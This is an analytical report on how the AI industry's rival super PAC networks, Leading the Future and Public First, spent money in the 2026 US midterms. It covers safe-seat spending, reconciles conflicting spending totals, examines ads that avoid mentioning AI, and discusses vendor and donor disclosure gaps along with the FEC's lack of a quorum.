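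Some of the money went to candidates who were far ahead even in their primaries. Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in the Democratic primary for Massachusetts' 6th District, where he led by 15 to 20 points, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). In Kentucky's Senate race, Leading the Future announced $750,000 for Representative Andy Barr, from the Republican primary through the general election. That race was not among those White rated as competitive in the fall.

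AI groups' fall spending in safe House seats is harder to identify, because White combines their money with crypto money in each race. For example, the $512,385 that supported Representative Josh Gottheimer in New Jersey's 5th District could have come from either industry or both. The $150,000 that supported Representative Ben Cline in Virginia's 6th District was probably crypto money, because crypto groups made purchases of about $150,000 each in 26 seats.

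White thinks groups spend on sure winners to buy or reward loyalty. The clearest examples come from crypto super PACs, which spent about $1 million in the general election on each of three House Democrats in seats rated solid or likely for their party: Janelle Bynum of Oregon, Steven Horsford of Nevada and Derek Tran of California. All three had voted for the industry's two most important bills. The money could not have improved their chances much, but they and their colleagues could see that the industry remembered their votes.

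The groups also want access, meaning a better chance that a member of Congress will listen when they call. Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, described the goal differently, telling Axios in July that the money would go toward "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." Safe seats suit that goal because a member who wins easily may stay in Congress for decades and rise to lead a committee. However, none of the reporting on the safe-seat money links an AI super PAC's ad to a change in how a member voted, and Congress has not yet held the votes that matter most to these groups.

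Another explanation, which Sledge offers on The Intercept's podcast, is that the networks may just want "a few friends in Congress" who can stop regulation. Blocking a bill takes far fewer people than passing one. A committee chair can decline to take it up, and 41 senators can keep most bills from reaching a final vote.

This explanation fits only part of what Leading the Future wants. A few allies could help stop Congress from imposing strict new rules, but they could not pass the single national framework the group was founded to promote. That would take majorities in both chambers, and safe seats can supply only some of the votes. If Congress does nothing, the state laws that Leading the Future complains about stay in force. A small group of members who can block bills would therefore be more useful to Public First, which opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

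Backing sure winners also improves a group's record. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told a crypto newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to the losing side. A success rate counts a $150,000 purchase in a safe seat the same as a $64 million campaign in Ohio, so a group can raise its rate by spending small amounts in safe seats.

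The record matters because these groups rely on politicians believing they are powerful. Before the New York primary, a commentator in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) predicted that whichever side won would use its victories to convince politicians of its power.

Winning loyalty from candidates and raising the win rate seem the most likely reasons for the safe-seat spending in the fall, since an ad can do both without changing any votes. But these reasons do not explain why the AI networks mostly stayed out of close races, because a group can spend on both kinds of race. Fairshake, whose methods they copied, supported dozens of sure winners and also spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race and $13.5 million on the one in Nebraska. In the fall, the AI networks adopted Fairshake's cheap support for sure winners but mostly left out the expensive spending on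 close races. Sledge attributes this to public hostility toward AI.

### The exception in South Carolina

Leading the Future spent money to support only one candidate in contested general election races, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Graham, a Republican, took over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes the seat as normally safe for Republicans. But a New York Times/Siena poll published on October 28 showed Graham tied at 48 percent with the Democrat, Annie Andrews.

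Graham was an unusually open ally of the industry. At a debate in August, when many other Republicans were moving away from the issue, Graham said, "We need to build data centers."

The race fits the safe-seat strategy better than it first appears. AI groups had already supported Graham in the Republican runoff, whose winner would ordinarily have been safe in November. When the general election turned out to be close, Leading the Future's network had to either spend more or leave an ally without help. Building the Future spent $2.5 million on the race from mid-October, which looks more like an attempt to protect an earlier investment than a decision to compete for close seats.

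Published totals for Graham range from nearly $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Rouhandeh reported $4.5 million from "AI booster groups" in Newsweek on October 30. White reported nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff, on November 4. Stan reported $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future on November 5.

All three figures are well above the $2.3 million that The Intercept's percentages imply, mainly because the $2.3 million covers only general election spending through October 26. The remaining $1.8 million to $2.5 million must have gone to the runoff or the last week of the campaign. The $4.8 million almost certainly includes runoff spending, although Stan calls it a general election bet. If it didn't, the network would have had to more than double its general election spending on Graham in eight days.

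The differences among the three totals are harder to explain, but the most likely cause is how each source handled the filings. Late in a campaign, super PACs must report large expenditures within 24 hours and then list them again in their regular reports. A tally can therefore be too low if it misses the newest notices, or too high if it counts the same expenditure twice. Timing does not explain the differences, because White's figure is the lowest even though it came out after Newsweek's. Neither does the range of groups, since White's "AI money" should cover at least the two super PACs that Stan counts.

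Rouhandeh attributes the $4.5 million to third-quarter filings, but the figure cannot have come from those filings alone, because they end on September 30, before Building the Future had bought any ads. If $4.5 million had already been spent to support Graham by then, the final total would have been about $7 million, which is higher than any published count. The article also gets some basic facts wrong, including Andrews's first name, so its figure is the least reliable. The published counts only narrow the total to between $4 million and $5 million. By every count, Graham, who lost, was the largest beneficiary of pro-industry AI money in the general election.

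### The last week

Sledge warned that there was still time for a burst of spending after the article appeared. Leading the Future spent a total of about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED reporting that Stan cites. Its total was $7.4 million on October 26, so it appears to have spent about $2.6 million more in the final eight days.

WIRED's figure does not show how much of this late money went to Graham, but it is possible to set limits. If none of it had gone to contested races, the two networks' share for the year would have stayed at about 5 percent. If Leading the Future had divided it the same way as its earlier spending, the share would have been 6 percent. If every dollar had gone to Graham, the share would have reached 9 percent. Contested races would then have received just under half of Leading the Future's general election money, which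 is about the most they could have received if the money went "mostly" to safe seats.

Public First had only just begun to spend, so it could also have raised the share that went to contested races. Raising it from the estimated 6 percent to 10 percent would have taken another $2.8 million in those races in the last week, and there is little sign that Public First spent that much. In the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election, the only general election spending White attributes to Public First is the $600,000 against Evans. White gives no spending figures for the four races that were still undecided.

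The finding therefore still holds when the last week is included, although "about 5 to 9 percent" is a safer description of the whole campaign than "5 percent". Leading the Future also finished with just over $20 million left, about twice what it had spent on the general election. It had evidently decided to keep the money, either to use later or because it did not think more ads would help.

### Why other trackers give different totals

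White puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, almost $20 million more than The Intercept's total for the two networks. Sataua (2026) gives the same total in the Fortune article *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Tech Influence Watch covers spending through November 3, eight days later than The Intercept's analysis, and includes AI-focused super PACs outside the two networks.

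| Source | Spending through | Groups counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | October 26 | Super PACs in the Leading the Future and Public First networks | $59.2 million |
| Rouhandeh | Not clear, published October 30 | "AI booster" and "AI skeptic" groups | About $50 million |
| White | November 3 | All AI-focused super PACs | $79 million |

Other published figures account for most of the gap between Sledge's and White's counts. Dream NYC and Chris Larsen's group, You Can Push Back, spent about $6 million on Bores. You Can Push Back also spent almost $1 million on Manny Rutinel, the Democrat who ran against Evans in Colorado. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, put about $2 million into Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine and Iowa. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million by mid-October, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million. Adding Leading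 the Future's last $2.6 million makes roughly $17 million. White does not publish this breakdown, and Tomorrow Together may not have spent everything it announced, but the gap is no reason to think either count is badly wrong.

As another rough check on The Intercept's figure of $59.2 million, the committee totals add up to about $58 million, though they come from different dates. White, writing in *Tech Influence Watch* in October, credited Think Big with $18.1 million, Jobs and Democracy PAC with $15.5 million and American Mission with $13.8 million. Public First's Republican affiliate had received about $8.2 million to spend by Koltai's count, and Building the Future reported $2.5 million.

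Newsweek's count is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Rouhandeh reports more than $29 million from pro-AI groups and $21 million from groups skeptical of AI. The article says only two candidates, Valerie Foushee and the Texas Republican Carlos De La Cruz, received more than $1 million in support from the skeptical groups, but Public First alone had spent about $13 million supporting Bores. Newsweek may have left out candidates who had already lost. If so, its totals can't be used to compare the primaries with the general election.

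White's guide also says that 72 percent of the money went to competitive races. This seems to contradict The Intercept, but both statistics can be correct because they measure different things for different groups. White's figure combines AI money with more than twice as much crypto money, and it counts close primaries as competitive races. For general elections, it counts only races that the Cook Political Report, an independent election newsletter, rated as a toss-up or as leaning to one party. The Ohio Senate race, where almost all of the spending was crypto money, accounts for more than a third of the competitive total. The Bores primary accounts for about another $27 million.

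The Bores race also accounts for the Democrats' lead in White's totals by party. White counts $50.2 million in AI money that helped Democrats and $28.8 million that helped Republicans. The count treats money for or against a candidate in a Democratic primary as helping Democrats, so the gap may not mean that the industry favored them. Without the Bores race, the Democratic figure falls to about $23 million, less than the Republican one.

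The wider count qualifies The Intercept's finding in one respect, because some smaller AI groups spent money in contested general election races, which the two large networks mostly avoided. Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million supporting Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 supporting Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 supporting Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all in competitive Senate races. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, bringing the total to about $2.6 million, nearly as much as the two networks combined had put into contested races by October 26. These smaller groups had far less money than Leading the Future.

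## How the ads presented candidates to voters

Most of the two networks' ads for candidates did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big, Leading the Future's affiliate for Democrats, told voters they could trust the Democratic House candidate Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission, Leading the Future's affiliate for Republicans, promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both ads.

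Koltai opens the Bellingcat investigation with these two ads. The investigation covers more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates. Its examples come from Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public archive where anyone can look up a political advertiser and watch its videos. The links cover January 1 to October 23, 2026, which includes the primaries and most of the fall campaign. The archive holds only ads bought through Google, such as those on YouTube, so it leaves out the networks' television spots, mailers and text messages.

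Public First's affiliates did the same thing within a single state. Defending Our Values PAC supported Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican running in the San Antonio area, with a pro-Trump ad, while Jobs and Democracy PAC supported Colin Allred, a Democrat running in Dallas, with an ad critical of Trump. Few voters would have seen both ads. None of these four ads mentioned AI, and Koltai found that ads from the AI-funded groups often left it out.

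Koltai's headline calls this advertising "contradictory". Each ad may describe its candidate accurately, since McAdams opposes Trump's movement and Gober supports it. The contradiction is in the sponsor's apparent reasons, because nobody can sincerely want to elect one candidate for opposing MAGA and another for supporting it. The sponsor must therefore have some other reason for the spending.

AI-funded ads about Trump also resembled many other campaign ads in 2026. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) covers broadcast television ads in House and Senate races from January 2025 to June 2026. More than 70 percent of the airings for Republican candidates mentioned Trump, as did 50 percent of those for Democrats.

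Other ads also used familiar subjects. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* reported that Think Big promoted Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, two former members of Congress from Illinois, partly for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. American Mission ran biographical ads for Gober and for Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. One of the networks praised Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma". Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*, mocked the wording as generic.

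### Why AI groups advertise on other subjects

The networks choose candidates for their positions on AI but promote them to voters for a different reason. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesperson, told NBC News that the group looks for "the most pro-innovation candidates when it comes to AI", using a questionnaire and a review of each candidate's statements and record. The group can choose candidates this way without considering what voters think about AI.

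The choice of message matters once the group has to help its candidate win. Political consultants commonly test several draft messages in polls of likely voters to see which one gains the candidate the most support. If a message about AI rules, the sponsor's own cause, doesn't do better than messages about health care, immigration or Trump, running it wastes money.

In a primary, an ad about AI usually won't do better than one about other issues. The candidates belong to the same party and agree on most policies, so ads tend to argue over who will fight hardest for what the party's voters already want. Public First's Brad Carson told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that people were worried about the cost of living and corruption. Sledge similarly wrote in The Intercept in May 2026 that voters are "not motivated by the idea of electing pro-crypto, pro-AI,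 pro-gambling people".

The AI industry's unpopularity is a separate reason most of these ads did not mention AI. Even if voters cared a great deal about AI, an ad praising a candidate as a friend of the industry could lose votes. The Texas Tribune connects the omission to polls showing that a majority of voters are skeptical of the technology and do not want data centers in their communities. In October 2025, before the first candidate ads appeared, a critic of technology companies told Democracy.News that the groups would not "run ads in your district saying AI chat bots are good for kids".

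Voters' low interest in AI and their dislike of it both gave Leading the Future reason to leave AI out of its ads, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Public First is a better test because its position is popular. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed the technology down. Yet Public First's candidate ads also mostly left AI out. Fear of an unpopular message doesn't explain that well, so low interest was probably the more important reason, at least in the early primaries.

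This comparison is imperfect because Public First may have wanted to avoid questions about its funding. The group argues for popular rules, but its best-known backer is an AI company, and an ad about AI gives reporters and opponents a reason to ask who paid for it.

### The ads before and after the backlash

Sledge reported in October that AI super PACs were "changing tactics" because of a backlash in both parties. The backlash may explain why the networks spent so little on close races in the fall, but it does not explain why their ads didn't mention AI, since they had left it out from the start.

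Leading the Future released its first two candidate ads in late 2025. CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the ad for Gober did not mention AI directly and referred only to "promoting American technology investment" in the race with China. The other, the early ad against Alex Bores, openly argued against state AI laws. By February, the network had turned to the Palantir ads.

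That month, NBC News found no reference to AI in the networks' ads for the year's first primaries, in Texas and North Carolina. Wieder wrote in June that both networks had "largely shied away" from ads that mention AI, with the Bores race as the big exception. Koltai described the same practice the day before the November election.

Public distrust of AI also predated 2026. Gold cites a Pew survey from November 2025 in which nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The groups could have expected a hostile response and planned around it, as the critic in Democracy.News thought they would. But their silence cannot have been a reaction to later events such as the New York primary or the growing anger over data centers in 2026.

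Opposition to data centers grew quickly. Common Dreams cites a Heatmap News poll in which Americans opposed them by 71 percent to 21 percent, a shift of 49 points in a year. If the super PACs were responding to public anger, their ads should have mentioned AI less and less over the same period. But the ads mentioned AI so rarely at the beginning that there was little room for a decline.

Leading the Future became slightly more open about one part of its agenda in the fall, when Building the Future, which Citation Needed called "a pro-data center arm" of the network, began advertising. Polls had shown months earlier how unpopular data centers were. The new group spent money on only one race, so its ads are weak evidence of a wider change, but they do not fit a simple account in which the industry learned to hide its agenda.

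### The ads that did mention AI

Both networks talked about AI mainly through their nonprofits. In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the super PAC Leading the Future would work on midterm races, while its nonprofit, Build American AI, would run the ads about policy.

Build American AI also sought out social media creators. WIRED (2026) obtained sample messages warning that China could get Americans' personal data and take their jobs if it won the AI race. One ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" A staff member involved in the campaign told WIRED that the organizers wanted creators to mention why beating China was important.

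Public First Action, the nonprofit on the other side, ran an ad in northern New Jersey warning that Congress could leave people vulnerable to harm from AI. The ad opened with AI-generated women smiling on social media, next to AI-generated headlines, according to The New York Times' *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (2026). It was probably part of the same campaign as the ad asking viewers to call Representative Josh Gottheimer about AI safeguards.

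Public First's network started running the New Jersey ad, which warned voters about AI, on February 23. At about the same time, the network's Democratic affiliate was supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. Foushee sat on a House task force on AI, and a proposed data center had become a major dispute in her district. NBC News reported that the affiliate's ad mentioned neither the data center nor AI policy, and presented her as a progressive who would stand up to Trump and oppose immigration raids.

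An ad meant to win a primary can use any message that persuades voters, but one meant to change opinion on AI policy has to mention AI. The tax limit on nonprofits' election work probably also encourages groups to keep the two kinds of ad separate.

In New York, the super PACs themselves ran ads about AI. Some were for or against the RAISE Act. Another, from Leading the Future's side, linked Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive convicted of fraud, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores for the state Assembly in 2022. The narrator asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

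That question implies that somebody should be shaping AI safety for children. Leading the Future had attacked Bores largely for trying to impose safety rules, but here it raised the same concerns as people who wanted such rules. The ad suggests that its makers knew most voters favored safety rules.

The most direct case for AI came from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future in Kansas, where AI groups spent $81,000 to support Senator Roger Marshall. White reports that the Alliance bought an ad promoting AI and warning that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The ad also drew on many Republican voters' existing dislike of these two left-wing politicians.

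The sum was about a thousandth of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in the election. On the other side, Tomorrow Together put $2.5 million into ads against Marshall and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*.

### What the sponsors wanted and what viewers heard

The ad for Gober comes closer than most to stating its sponsor's aims. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) quotes Leading the Future's mission as opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The ad told Texas viewers that Gober would support technology investment to "defeat China", which is the same argument without the word AI. It didn't mention the policy the group wants most, a single national rule for AI. A Republican who wanted to beat China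 might still have wanted Texas to write its own rules.

American Mission also played a large part in introducing Gober to voters. It accounted for nearly half of the ad spending on Gober's behalf in the primary, according to AdImpact figures in The Texas Tribune.

The gap is wider in Public First's support for Celeste Maloy, a Republican representative from Utah. The network spent more than $950,000 on Maloy and used President Trump's endorsement to promote her. An ad in the race began, "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down.'" But Trump's White House had urged Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome, a step that Public First opposes without stronger federal safeguards.

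Public First may have done this because it needs allies who can win Republican primaries if it wants Republican votes for AI safeguards, and praise from Trump helps with that. The group told Wieder that it was backing Maloy as "someone who's worked the issue" of AI regulation and as a leader among Republicans in Congress. Maloy's opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected that the group backed Maloy because of Chris Stewart, a Public First co-founder who previously held the seat, and the two candidates had similar positions on a disputed Utah data center. Viewers could not have learned either motive from the ad.

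Some candidates stated their views on AI elsewhere, most often on their campaign websites. The table draws on The Texas Tribune, NBC News, Koltai and CNN's Gold.

| Candidate | Network | Themes of the ad | The candidate's own position on AI or technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | Loyalty to Trump, technology investment to "defeat China" | Policies to win "the global technology race" |
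| Jessica Steinmann, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | Law enforcement, affordability, "American innovation" | Less regulation, to keep the US ahead of China in AI |
| Carlos De La Cruz, Republican, Texas | Public First | Support for Trump | Stronger export controls on chips and better security at AI labs |
| Colin Allred, Democrat, Texas | Public First | Opposition to Trump | A federal framework that leaves state AI laws in force |
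| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Public First | Immigration raids, holding Trump accountable | Regulation of data centers to limit their effects on energy and the environment |

The positions in the last column mostly match what each network wants, so the selection process seems to have worked. De La Cruz and Allred both want export controls on advanced chips, and they agree more on AI than their ads suggest. Public First could have run the same ad for both of them on export controls, but it chose to present them as opposites.

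Public First also supported Alex Mealer, another Texas Republican, who told The Texas Tribune that the country needed "clear, uniform regulations" with safeguards and promised to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That position sounds closer to Leading the Future's program, although Public First does not rule out a national standard. Public First's affiliate spent about $234,000 on Mealer, but its ads did not mention AI, so they gave voters no reason to ask which kind of national standard Mealer wanted.

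### Whether voters were misled

The groups and their defenders can fairly say that this is common practice, since organizations concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long run ads on whatever subject would win the election, as NBC News points out. Carson argues that the concerns in Public First's ads are "inseparable from AI" because the technology will affect jobs and the cost of living. Hunt says the debate over AI is "still in its infancy" and expects more discussion of it in later elections.

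Carson's argument works better for an ad about jobs, which has some connection with AI policy, than for one quoting Trump's praise of Maloy, which has almost none. The practice is common, but critics object that voters cannot see what the sponsor hopes to gain, and that remains a problem even though crypto groups cause it too.

Common Dreams quotes Ryan Cooper's prediction in The American Prospect that any messaging from one AI super PAC would "almost certainly be dishonest". This is too strong for many of the positive ads. Jackson and Bean did vote for the Affordable Care Act, so voters who supported them for that reason were right about their records. The charge is more convincing for attack ads, where a group accuses a candidate of something the group itself may not object to. The best example is Leading the Future's attack on Bores over Palantir, since a co-founder of Palantir was one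 of the network's backers.

How much it matters that the ads omit AI also depends on whether the money changes candidates' views. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the groups were mainly trying "to elect kindred spirits" who already agreed with them. If so, a voter can find out most of what the sponsor knows by reading the candidate's website. But an ad about immigration raids gives voters no reason to look up the candidate's position on AI.

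Ian Vandewalker, an expert on money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that candidates typically notice who is spending on their behalf. He expects lawmakers to listen to an industry that has spent heavily on elections, and thinks some may be afraid to anger it. Voters watching ads from Leading the Future's affiliate usually don't know which industry is helping the candidate or what it wants, but a candidate who sees them after filling in Leading the Future's questionnaire does.

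## Delaware companies, nonprofits and what voters could find out

Voters could look up the sponsor of an ad, such as Think Big or American Mission, in FEC records. The records show who funded Leading the Future's super PACs and which candidates the money helped or hurt, but not which firms did most of the work. Public First's filings have a different gap, because most of its super PACs' money came from a nonprofit that does not name its donors.

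### What a super PAC must report

A super PAC files regular reports on the money it takes in and pays out. It must give the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that wants stricter campaign finance rules, explains in a complaint to the FEC that the names show voters who is working for a committee. They also help reveal illegal coordination, which can happen when a super PAC and a candidate share a consultant.

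The duty does not always extend to subcontractors. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it need not list the firms its media consultant hired, because the consultant was a separate business, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. In later cases the FEC required campaigns to name the final recipient when a vendor was only passing money along. In one, Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate, paid a phone bank company through a media firm to hide his campaign's connection to the company, which had ties to the white supremacist David Duke.

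### Following one payment

On January 23, 2026, Think Big paid Lantern Production Consultants LLC $326,002 for cable, digital and print advertising. City & State reported the same sum for the ad attacking Alex Bores over Palantir, so the payment was almost certainly for that ad.

Most of the money's route is public. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $50 million to Leading the Future in 2025, and Leading the Future had sent $10 million to Think Big by April 2026. Think Big paid Lantern but listed no company that Lantern hired, so its filings do not show who produced the ad or bought the cable time.

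Nearly all of the two affiliates' spending went the same way. American Mission used a second company, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

| | American Mission | Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| Company it paid | Summit Ridge Media Group | Lantern Production Consultants |
| Company formed in Delaware | October 30, 2025 | October 30, 2025 |
| Company's address | Mail center in Reno, Nevada | Mail center in Sparks, Nevada |
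| Paid to the company by late April 2026 | $4.2 million | $6.5 million |
| Share of the super PAC's spending by then | 95% | 97% |
| Paid to the company by October 2026 | $17.4 million | $21.3 million |

The April figures come from the complaint, which lists every reported payment. The October figures, which add up to $38.7 million, are The Intercept's, as summarized by Bot Mutiny. They are plausible, since Think Big had received $25 million by mid-October, enough to cover its payments. White's October totals for the two super PACs' independent expenditures were lower, at $18.1 million for Think Big and $13.8 million for American Mission, but the companies also handled other costs, such as polling and research. Those costs made up 23 percent of Think Big's payments through April but less than 1 percent of American Mission's. The $3.6 million gap between American Mission's two October totals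 is therefore harder to explain, unless those costs grew or the two counts end on different dates.

By the end of March, Think Big had paid Lantern about $600,000 for polling, without naming a pollster, and $13,500 for no stated purpose. Several other payments are a round sum plus $25, including three of $20,025 for "strategy consulting", and one is just a $25 processing fee. Lantern may have been passing on other firms' bills with a bank charge added. That would fit the complaint's account of the company but doesn't prove it.

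### The complaint and the defense

Campaign Legal Center filed the complaint on May 5, 2026. It accuses both super PACs of naming the two companies instead of the "ultimate payees", in violation of 52 U.S.C. § 30104(b)(5)(A), which requires committees to report whom they pay.

The argument applies the tests from the Mondale opinion. Neither company has a website, and neither seems to have clients outside Leading the Future's network. Summit Ridge's only other known client is American Mission Florida, a state committee that Leading the Future funds entirely and that supported Byron Donalds for governor. The companies billed for polling, television, text messages, mail and several kinds of consulting, which campaigns usually buy from different specialists. Campaign Legal Center infers that the companies are extensions of the super PACs and that other firms did the work.

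Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that those firms might want to stay hidden because working against AI regulation is controversial and because the network helps both parties, while politicians press consultants to serve only one. Shanna Ports, one of the group's lawyers, told The Intercept only that this was "possible".

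The practice also occurs outside the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against Lead Left PAC, which spent $2.4 million on ads in Democratic primaries, and against Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas. Herrera's 2026 campaign reported paying more than 99 percent of its money to a firm that Campaign Legal Center could not find in any state's corporate records.

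The strongest evidence against Leading the Future's affiliates concerns the companies' lack of other clients. The evidence about who controls the companies is weaker because, by the complaint's own account, public records do not show whether either one has its own officers or employees. The complaint's figure of $125 million for the network's funding counts Andreessen Horowitz's gifts twice, as Bellingcat did, but that mistake does not affect the allegation.

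According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future told WIRED that its tactics were legal. It did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. It could make at least one serious legal argument. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against Donald Trump's MAGA PAC, partly because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only when the first recipient was "merely a conduit". If Lantern hired and supervised its suppliers, Think Big's reports might be legal under that reading. Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued the FEC over the dismissal, and the case was still on appeal when the group filed its complaint about the AI super PACs.

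Nobody has established a violation. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint, and it currently cannot.

### A commission that cannot vote

The FEC needs four commissioners to approve an enforcement action and has two, both Democrats. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the commission has been unable to meet for more than a year and a half. It has a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of which are close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. The commission lost its quorum in spring 2025, before Leading the Future existed, so it has never been able to act against the network.

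Five days before the complaint arrived, the commission's chair, Shana Broussard, asked the Senate in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026) to act immediately on President Trump's two nominees, both Republicans. The Senate Rules Committee did not advance them until December 1, four weeks after the election.

The law still applies while the FEC lacks a quorum. The Justice Department can bring criminal cases, and the FEC can resume enforcement once it has a quorum again, as Garrett (2025) explained for the Congressional Research Service. The payments to the two companies began in December 2025, so the five-year limit for bringing a case will not start to expire until late 2030. But FEC enforcement takes four votes, so if the commission has exactly four members, any one of them could block it.

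Super PACs kept filing reports during this period, so voters could still look up donors and spending, but they had no chance of learning before the election whether omitting the missing names was legal.

### Public First's unnamed donors

Campaign Legal Center's complaint does not concern Public First, whose secrecy is about where its money comes from. Its super PACs' filings show how much they received from Public First Action, the network's central nonprofit, but not who funded the nonprofit. In April, Anthropic was Public First Action's only disclosed donor, Axios reported.

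Anthropic, the nonprofit's only known donor, barred the use of its money in elections. If the nonprofit kept to those terms, Anthropic's money did not pay for the ads. The gift may have freed other money for elections, but the people who gave that money remain unknown.

Public First has given no more detail about its donors than Brad Carson's remark that some work at other technology companies, and the law does not require it to name them. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors either. Citation Needed points out that moving money through several committees and a nonprofit obscures its source, which is true of both networks.

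Leading the Future's payments raise the more serious legal question, because the law may require its affiliates to name their suppliers. But Public First withholds information that is more useful to a voter deciding whether to trust an ad, because knowing who paid for an ad usually reveals more about its purpose than knowing who filmed it.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a case study from September, treats the two sides as parts of one industry effort. It says AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. That total includes Anthropic's restricted money and may repeat the complaint's double counting.

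### Whether Leading the Future was "going dark"

Public First's spokesperson used the phrase "going dark" about Leading the Future, which in campaign jargon usually means that a group has stopped advertising. Leading the Future had become quieter, but it was still outspending Public First on the general election and kept spending in the final week.

Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) quotes an anonymous Democratic fundraiser making a similar claim about Leading the Future: "They're trying to hide right now." The quote supports the idea that the group wanted less attention, but it does not show that the group had found a new way to conceal its spending.

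The network's undisclosed spending cannot have been a change of tactics in response to what happened in the fall, because the secrecy was already in place while the network was spending freely on primaries. The Delaware companies were formed in October 2025 and received their first payments that December, before the primaries began. Axios reported the creation of the nonprofit Build American AI also in October 2025. By spring 2026, the nonprofit was running a social media campaign, which Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) criticized for using undisclosed influencer ads.

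If Leading the Future had later moved money from its super PACs to a nonprofit, it would have had to report the transfer like any other payment. Its network held $34 million in its last report before October 26 and just over $20 million after the election. General election spending could account for up to $10 million of that roughly $14 million drop. The network could therefore have moved several million dollars to a nonprofit, but not most of its money.

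Donors could have stayed out of these records by giving directly to the nonprofit Build American AI. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, and filings cannot show whether its supporters stopped giving or switched to the nonprofit. Public First has offered no evidence that they switched.

The network added a new name in October, when a super PAC called Building the Future began advertising for Senator Darline Graham. But the group reported its spending, and trackers quickly identified it as part of the network.

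### AI Money Watch

In the weeks before the New York primary, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that used FEC filings to make Leading the Future's spending easier to follow. According to Common Dreams, the site showed all 21 races in which the network had spent money through its two affiliates and the 13 candidates the network had endorsed.

The site was useful because neither the affiliates' names nor most of their ads mentioned AI. It also gave fuller totals than some other sources. For example, it listed $1.4 million in support for Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, while Transformer's list of top races included two payments worth about $313,000. The three candidates who had received the most help at that point, Jackson, Melissa Bean and Ritchie Torres, were all Democrats, which might have surprised voters who knew the network mainly for its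 Republican donors.

Demand Progress wanted to persuade voters as well as inform them. Colin McGlynn, its AI policy adviser, said the site showed which candidates the super PAC "is buying", and argued that politicians who took money from opponents of all regulation had "lost credibility". Leading the Future says it supports a national framework with guardrails, which contradicts McGlynn's description of its position. Common Dreams called the super PACs' spending "dark money", although their main donors are on record.

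AI Money Watch relied on FEC filings, so it could not identify the firms behind Lantern and Summit Ridge or show what Build American AI spent on issue ads. It also covered only one of the two networks. A voter in Manhattan could use it to find the $5.7 million that Leading the Future had by then spent against Bores, but not the millions that Public First was spending on the other side.

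## Public hostility to AI and other explanations for the retreat

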